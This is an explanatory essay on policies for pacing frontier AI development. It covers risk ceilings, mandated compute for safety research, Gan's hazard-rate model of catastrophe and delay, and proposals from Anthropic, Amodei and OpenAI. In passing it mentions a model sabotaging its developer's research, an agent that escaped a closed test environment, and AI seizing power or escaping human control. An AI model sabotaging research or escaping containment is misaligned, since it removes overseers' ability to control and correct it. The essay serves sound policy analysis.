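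Software has the same problem. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes how AI systems found serious flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure. Programmers could use the findings to repair the software, but criminals could use them to break in. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, expects other capabilities to cause similar races between protection and misuse. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has described a "defenders window", which OpenAI explains as a limited period when the most advanced AI can help defenders. In such cases, who gets to use a technology first may matter more than which technology people develop.

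A purely defensive technology can also increase danger. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, partly because a country that felt protected from retaliation might be more willing to strike first.

Research on AI safety is hard to classify too. One method trains a language model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it to get AI to do what people want, and it later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. A rule requiring AI companies to spend more on safety research would therefore have to define what counts as safety research.

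The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests a way round this in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. A company would have to use a minimum share of its computing power for safety research and publish the results and nearly all of the code. If it secretly used this share to make its models more capable, it would supply all the computing power and its rivals would get the benefit. The group would start with a share as low as 5 per cent, which would do little harm even if companies misused all of it, and later raise it to perhaps 25 per cent.

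Under this remedy, though, companies might study less relevant models to avoid revealing how their best ones work. The AI Futures Project would allow some exceptions, approved by outside auditors, but says it is unsure what arrangement would be best.

### A ceiling on risk

A rule can also set a risk ceiling, which lets a developer continue as long as its probability of causing a catastrophe in a given period stays below a set limit. In the AI Futures Project's example, each leading AI company would be allowed to cause an existential risk of at most 1 per cent per month.

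This rule requires the most evidence, because someone has to quantify the danger in advance. The group wants several independent assessors to have the same access to each company as its employees, and would combine the assessors' estimates into a weighted average. A risk ceiling suits nuclear power stations and aircraft because engineers can test their parts many times. American aviation rules, for example, limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to about one in a billion per flight-hour. Assessors have no comparable tests for whether a new AI system would seize power.

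If the risk could be measured, a ceiling on it would have advantages over a simple slowdown. A company that made its system safer could advance sooner, and one that caught a model sabotaging its research would have a reason to withdraw that model instead of just building the next one more slowly.

A monthly limit on risk can still allow a very large total risk. If three companies each caused a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe every month, the chance of catastrophe would be 42 per cent after 18 months and 60 per cent after 30. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its limit is enormously high by ordinary standards. It chose that limit because it thought a stricter one might let China overtake the United States.

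### Limiting danger and delay together

A government that fears both catastrophe and a foreign rival may want to limit risk and delay at the same time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows when it could meet both limits. Gan, an economist, models the period between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and an AI that outperforms top experts at almost every intellectual task. Catastrophe in the model means an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

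An AI developer divides its computing power between serving customers, making its models more capable and researching safety. The hazard rate at any time is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S),

where h is the state risk of having the current model in use, k is the transition risk from each unit of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each addition of about 0.69 to S halves the danger from every later model.

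In Gan's scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The government promises that the hazard rate will never exceed about 4.9 per cent a month for three companies together, or 1.6 per cent each. It also promises that no stage will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up.

Without any safety knowledge, the state risk of the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers must halve it almost six times. At the rate of progress in Gan's scenario, that would take about 17 months even if they used all the computing power. The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months. If safety research were less than 17/30, or 57 per cent, as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

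By the same arithmetic, stricter promises would require higher productivity. If the ceiling were halved, the danger would have to be halved once more, and the minimum productivity would rise from 57 to 67 per cent. If the original ceiling were kept but only six months of delay were allowed, the minimum would be 72 per cent.

Reaching 57 per cent is not enough to guarantee success, because that calculation leaves no computing power for building the AI. Gan therefore tests a policy that could be carried out. The developer uses all its computing power for safety research for the first year, then follows its original development schedule a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so work that would have taken half of it a year earlier takes only an eighth, leaving seven eighths for safety.

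This policy fulfils both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. Between 57 and 69 per cent, nobody knows whether another policy would fulfil them. At 69 per cent, the policy leaves an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent in the full-speed scenario. Customers would also lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services, and would receive no services for the first 30 months.

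The table compares this policy with two cheaper ones. The last three columns show the case where safety research is exactly as productive as in the scenario.

| Policy | Minimum productivity to keep both promises | Risk of catastrophe | Five-year services lost | Two-year services lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A year of safety research, then 87.5% of computing power on safety | 69% | 2% | 13% | 100% |
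| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% on safety | 100% | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |
| A year of safety research, then 5% on safety | 108% | 9% | 4.7% | 51% |

The 5 per cent in the last row is the share the developer usually spends on safety. The policy in that row would exceed the ceiling in Gan's scenario, because it stays within the ceiling only if research is more productive than Gan assumes.

The scenario's main inputs are judgments. The 75 per cent risk and the judgment that good regulation could reduce it to 40 per cent both come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a one-year pause at the start, which implies that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger, though nobody has measured whether it does. Gan notes that AI researchers' median estimates of the risk in surveys are only 5 to 10 per cent. A lower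 figure would not change the minimum productivity as long as the ceiling fell in proportion.

Gan also assumes that what researchers learn from early models still works on later ones. If half of those lessons stopped working by the end, the policy in the first row would need more productive safety research than in the scenario. This assumption is a serious weakness because the most dangerous systems may differ most from those that researchers can study now.

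Even a perfectly enforced ceiling on the hazard rate does not guarantee a low total risk. Thirty months at the ceiling would carry a 77.2 per cent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than development at full speed. The simulated policies carry much less risk because their hazard rates are far below the ceiling most of the time. A government that wanted a guarantee would have to limit the total risk directly.

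### Fixed slowdowns

The AI Futures Project recommends starting with rules that are easier to enforce than a risk ceiling. The simplest is a temporary pause in improving models, during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A later rule might require them to use at least 70 per cent of it for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research. An alternative would let them use AI for AI research only if that AI finished training at least nine months earlier.

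Auditors can check these limits more easily than they can estimate the probability of catastrophe. But such rules make the delay predictable and leave the risk uncertain. Under a ceiling on risk, the delay is harder to predict. In the simulations, if safety research were half as productive as in Gan's scenario, staying under the ceiling would require a delay of 25 months, about twice what the government promised.

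If safety research achieved nothing, some slowdowns would be worse than full speed, because people would spend longer exposed to dangerous models. In the scenario, restricting computing power for capability research would then raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making companies do their research with 21-month-old models would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the extra delay would come near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

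An early pause lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if researchers learn nothing from it. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the developer later moves through the dangerous stages more quickly. This benefit could disappear if rapid progress is itself especially dangerous, as it would be if Trammell and Aschenbrenner's ζ were above 1.

### Who measures the risk, and who can stop

Anthropic set its own rule for stopping in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. A company that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals, which is a reason to prefer shared rules. But the withdrawal also shows that a company can abandon its own promise when keeping it would hurt its business.

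Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, independent assessors would measure the risk and the American government would enforce the limit. The group expects companies to press assessors for favourable results, and warns that a government could use subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked. Some assessors already have extensive access to AI companies. But in its review of Anthropic, METR was cautious about how much it could rule out, and did not give the numerical estimates of risk that such a limit needs.

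In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that investing in safety is no longer enough and that companies must also improve their models more slowly, so that work to prevent the risks can keep up. He believes progress would still seem fast. According to Gan, Amodei thinks slower gains could allow an extra year or two for safety research and testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei adds principles for legislation and rejects comparing AI to a dice throw with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers and governments can change the odds.

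That is a fair criticism of any rule that treats the risk as constant, but it makes the choice of who controls the pace more important. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's concern about commercial pressure but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public. A company in that position could gain from rules that held its competitors back, even if its concern about safety was sincere.

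OpenAI's leaders had reached a similar view of the danger. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at maximum speed for much longer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that in November Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits based on a measure called perplexity.

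Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each word (or part of a word) that actually came next, its perplexity is

e^(−average of ln p).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. Better models have lower perplexity.

On November 30, Sam Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Companies could relax these limits as safety methods and human abilities improve, but would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI favours perplexity as the measure and would base the first limit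 on whether people can still monitor what models do.

Like the strong precautionary principle, the proposal requires evidence before a developer continues. But Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. However, OpenAI decided on that pause itself, and the proposal gives nobody else the power to order one.

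Perplexity would also not reflect some kinds of progress. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, can make the model much better at acting in the world without making it better at predicting text. Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure risk, because two equally capable models can have very different safeguards.

OpenAI accepts in its proposals for federal policy that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments should make the rules. But a government agency that measures risk may not have the power to stop anything. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed federal framework under which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate models before their release. The centre could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the evaluation missed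 its deadline. The rule would have little force unless the centre had enough staff to keep up with every new model.

An American regulator with the power to stop AI development would control only American companies. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because China relies partly on copying their work. A longer slowdown would need an international agreement, which the group thinks could make it last years or even decades. The group also warns that unused computing power would build up in the meantime, so if the agreement collapsed, development could resume much faster than before.
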